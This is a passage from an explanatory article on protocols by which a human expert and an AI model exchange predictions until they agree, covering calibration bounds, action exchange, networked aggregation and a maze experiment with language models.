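| Round 2, doctor | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
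| Round 3, model | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The model's first prediction reveals whether the patient is in A, so the doctor can reply with the true rate. The model then repeats her figure and the conversation ends. The squared error falls from 0.20 in round 1 to 0.19 in round 2, which is the lowest possible. Averaging the predictions each party would make alone would give a squared error of 0.195.

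### Why disagreement cannot last

If the second party is conversation calibrated, the outcome occurs on a fraction v of the days when the first party said v′ and the second replied v. As with a shift in the 2018 algorithm, moving from v′ to the observed rate v lowers the average squared error on those days by (v − v′)². In the example, the doctor always moves by 10 percentage points, which lowers the error by 0.01.

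A conversation continues only if the two announcements differ by at least ε. As long as at least a fraction δ of all conversations continue, each round lowers the average squared error over all days by at least ε²δ. (Days on which the parties have already agreed keep their final prediction.) The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the parties have agreed on all but a fraction δ of days. Aaronson proved the same limit for ideal reasoners.

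For agreement within 0.1 on 90% of days, the limit is 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds, which is far too many for a doctor. But real conversations may be much shorter, because this limit covers the worst case, in which the squared error falls from 1 to 0. If the first prediction is calibrated, its squared error is at most 0.25, which reduces the limit to about 250 rounds. If the error starts at 0.21 and even the parties' combined information could not bring it below 0.19, the limit is about 20 rounds.

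Reaching agreement can still take a long conversation. Aaronson constructed a case in which ideal reasoners need nearly 1/ε² messages when ε is very small, because each message resolves one disagreement and creates another of the same size.

The limit of 1,000 rounds also assumes perfect calibration. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any model into a conversation-calibrated party, but the number of days it needs grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³). With every constant set to 1, the algorithm needs a billion days in this example, and the remaining calibration error doubles the limit to 2,000 rounds.

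When n parties exchange predictions, the limit is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds if one central party and each of the others are conversation calibrated with each other. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies ideal reasoners who must first reach a common prior. Its worst-case limit on the number of messages they then need grows with the seventh power of the number of parties.

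### Exchanging recommended actions

A doctor may find it easier to recommend a treatment than to state a probability. In a second version of the protocol, each party announces only the action it considers best. Each party's predictions must be right on average for every combination of its own recommendation and the other party's most recent one.

Suppose a party rejects the other's recommended action because it expects its own to be better by more than ε, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions are right on average in such cases, so its own action is better by more than ε on average. Each round therefore raises average utility by at least εδ, which limits the exchange to about 1/(εδ) rounds. With ε and δ both set to 0.1, that is about 100 rounds instead of 1,000, although ε now measures a difference in utility.

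The drawback is that an action reveals less than a probability. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example that we can describe with three coins. Alice sees the first and third coins and Bob sees the second. The chance of the outcome starts at 50% and changes as follows:

- It rises by 20 points if the first coin is heads and falls by 20 if it is tails.
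- It rises by 15 points if the first two coins show an even number of tails and falls by 15 otherwise.
- It rises by 10 points if all three coins show an even number of tails and falls by 10 otherwise.

Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, she says 70%, he says 55%, and she then says 45%, which is correct given all three coins. If they exchange only recommended actions, and acting is best when the probability is above 50%, Alice recommends acting and Bob agrees. They settle on the wrong action, which happens for a quarter of all possible tosses.

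### Agreement without pooling

Exchanging probabilities doesn't always pool the parties' information either. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when a patient has one of two markers but not both. Each marker is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. The model receives only one marker as input, and the doctor knows only the other. Neither marker alone changes the probability of disease, so both parties predict 50% and agree immediately. Their predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they could have predicted every case with certainty if they had shared the markers themselves.

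Conversation calibration doesn't require a party to use what it knows. In the four-block example, the doctor could repeat the model's prediction of 20% or 40%. Those predictions are calibrated, so she would meet the condition and the parties would agree in round 2. But her predictions would not use her knowledge of B, and the squared error would stay at 0.20.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement that rules this out. On the days when a party said v after hearing v′, no model in a chosen class that uses only that party's own information may have a lower squared error than the constant prediction v. The doctor who repeats the model's predictions fails this test because, among patients for whom both parties said 40%, she could have lowered her squared error by saying 50% for members of B and 30% for the others.

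The guarantee also requires that whenever a model that uses both parties' information can beat a constant prediction, some model that uses only one party's information can beat it too, if only slightly. The class of linear models meets this condition because if a weighted sum of all the features is correlated with the outcome, then the doctor's part of the sum or the model's part must be too. Given enough days and rounds, the final predictions are then about as accurate as those of the best linear model of all the features, although neither party shares its features.

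In the example with two markers, this guarantees very little, because the best linear model also predicts 50% for everyone. The parties would need a richer way of communicating to discover the pattern.

Combining the parties' first predictions with a formula cannot replace the conversation, even for linear models. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) gives an example in which y is the sum of two numbers. Alice sees the first, which is unrelated to y, and Bob sees the second. Alice's best first prediction is always zero, so Bob learns nothing about her number from it. Bob's best first prediction is half his number. No formula can recover y from these two predictions, but Alice can if she gets another turn. If her number is 1 and Bob's is 2, he predicts 1, and she doubles that and adds her 1 to get 3.

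### Networks of predicting agents

Kearns, Roth and Ryu study networks in which predictions travel in only one direction. Each agent sees some of the features and the predictions of the agents that feed into it, fits a linear regression to these inputs, and passes on only its own prediction. If Alice predicts first and Bob last, no later agent can recover her number, and Bob's squared error is half the variance of y.

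A long enough chain solves the problem if any M consecutive agents together see all the features. Each agent's linear regression is multiaccurate for its inputs, which include the previous agent's prediction. As in a conversation, any change in the prediction therefore lowers the squared error by the average squared change. The error cannot fall below zero, so a long chain must contain M consecutive agents whose predictions barely differ. Those predictions are nearly multiaccurate for all the features, which makes them nearly as accurate as the best linear model.

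Adding agents side by side does not have the same effect as lengthening a chain. A central agent's error can remain large even if it receives predictions from agents that together see every feature. In Kearns and colleagues' experiments on two real datasets, accuracy quickly approached that of the best linear model as the chains grew longer.

Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*, found the best possible guarantee for such chains. In the worst case, the excess error over the best linear model may not shrink much until the chain has about M² agents. For a longer chain of D agents, the excess error is at most proportional to M²/D. If M is 10, the guarantee becomes useful only after about 100 agents, and with 1,000 agents it limits the excess error to 0.1 if the constant of proportionality is 1. Each worst case is constructed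 for a particular chain length. For any fixed population, the excess error eventually shrinks much faster, by at least a fixed fraction with every M further agents.

The network's design also matters. In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees one feature. With three or more features, no finite chain can guarantee a perfect result for every population if each agent also receives only one prediction. A suitable network can do so if each agent receives two. Its depth is proportional to d log d, where d is the number of features, and its number of agents is proportional to d², with a very large constant.

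### An experiment with AI agents

Shi and colleagues tested conversation calibration on pairs of AI agents navigating a small maze. Each agent saw half the squares, and the two exchanged messages for up to four rounds before choosing a move. When the agents were small networks trained for the task, success rose steadily over the rounds if they exchanged probabilities, but not if they exchanged actions.

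The researchers then distorted the probabilities by making them too extreme and pulling them towards the previous message, and success fell sharply. A correction based only on the speaker's own prediction recovered part of the loss, while one that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of it.

They also tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5, on 30 mazes with ten runs each. For three of the four, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging actions. For every model, a correction fitted on 100 mazes at least doubled the success rate of probability exchange after four rounds.

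Much of this gain may have had little to do with the conversation. The exit was always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any prediction favouring up or left with 50% each for down and right worked about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and only slightly worse for GPT-5. Success also remained far below that of the specially trained networks.

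### What the protocol asks of people

None of these studies tested the protocols on people, and there are reasons to doubt that people would meet the condition. In every round, a doctor's replies would have to be right on average at each level of the model's last prediction. In the earlier experiments, people tended to move only part of the way towards the advice they were given. If the doctor in the four-block example moved only halfway from the model's prediction to the true rate, she would hear 40% for a patient in both A and B and say 45%, when the true rate is 50%.

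An analyst can correct this kind of error. Shi and colleagues describe a biased reply as

reply = 0.5 + c × (p − 0.5) + λ × (previous announcement − 0.5)

where p is the probability the speaker should have given, c stretches or shrinks it, and λ pulls the reply towards the previous announcement. The halfway doctor has c = λ = 0.5. Past outcomes would show that when she says 45% after hearing 40%, the true rate is 50%. As long as c is above zero, the correction can recover p from the two announcements, given enough data. If she gives in completely, c is zero and her reply contains nothing to recover.

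If only one party is calibrated, part of the guarantee still applies. Each step of the proof requires only the party that is speaking to be calibrated, so a calibrated model's reply is at least as accurate on average as the person's last announcement. But the person's next reply can be less accurate, and the limit on the number of rounds no longer holds.

The model can also lose information it started with. Suppose the doctor says 90% for every patient, whatever the model predicts. The model could then reply with the overall rate of 30% and still be conversation calibrated, although its squared error would rise from 0.20 in round 1 to 0.21. The simple algorithm of Collina and colleagues would do much the same, because after the first round it uses only past outcomes and the other party's last announcement. An organisation should keep the model's first prediction and check whether the later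 ones are better.

Agreement alone is weak evidence that a conversation was useful. Aaronson points out that two parties who ignored all their evidence and both said 50% would agree before exchanging any messages. An organisation can tell a useful exchange from one side giving in by recording both parties' probabilities before they talk and comparing the squared errors once the outcomes are known.
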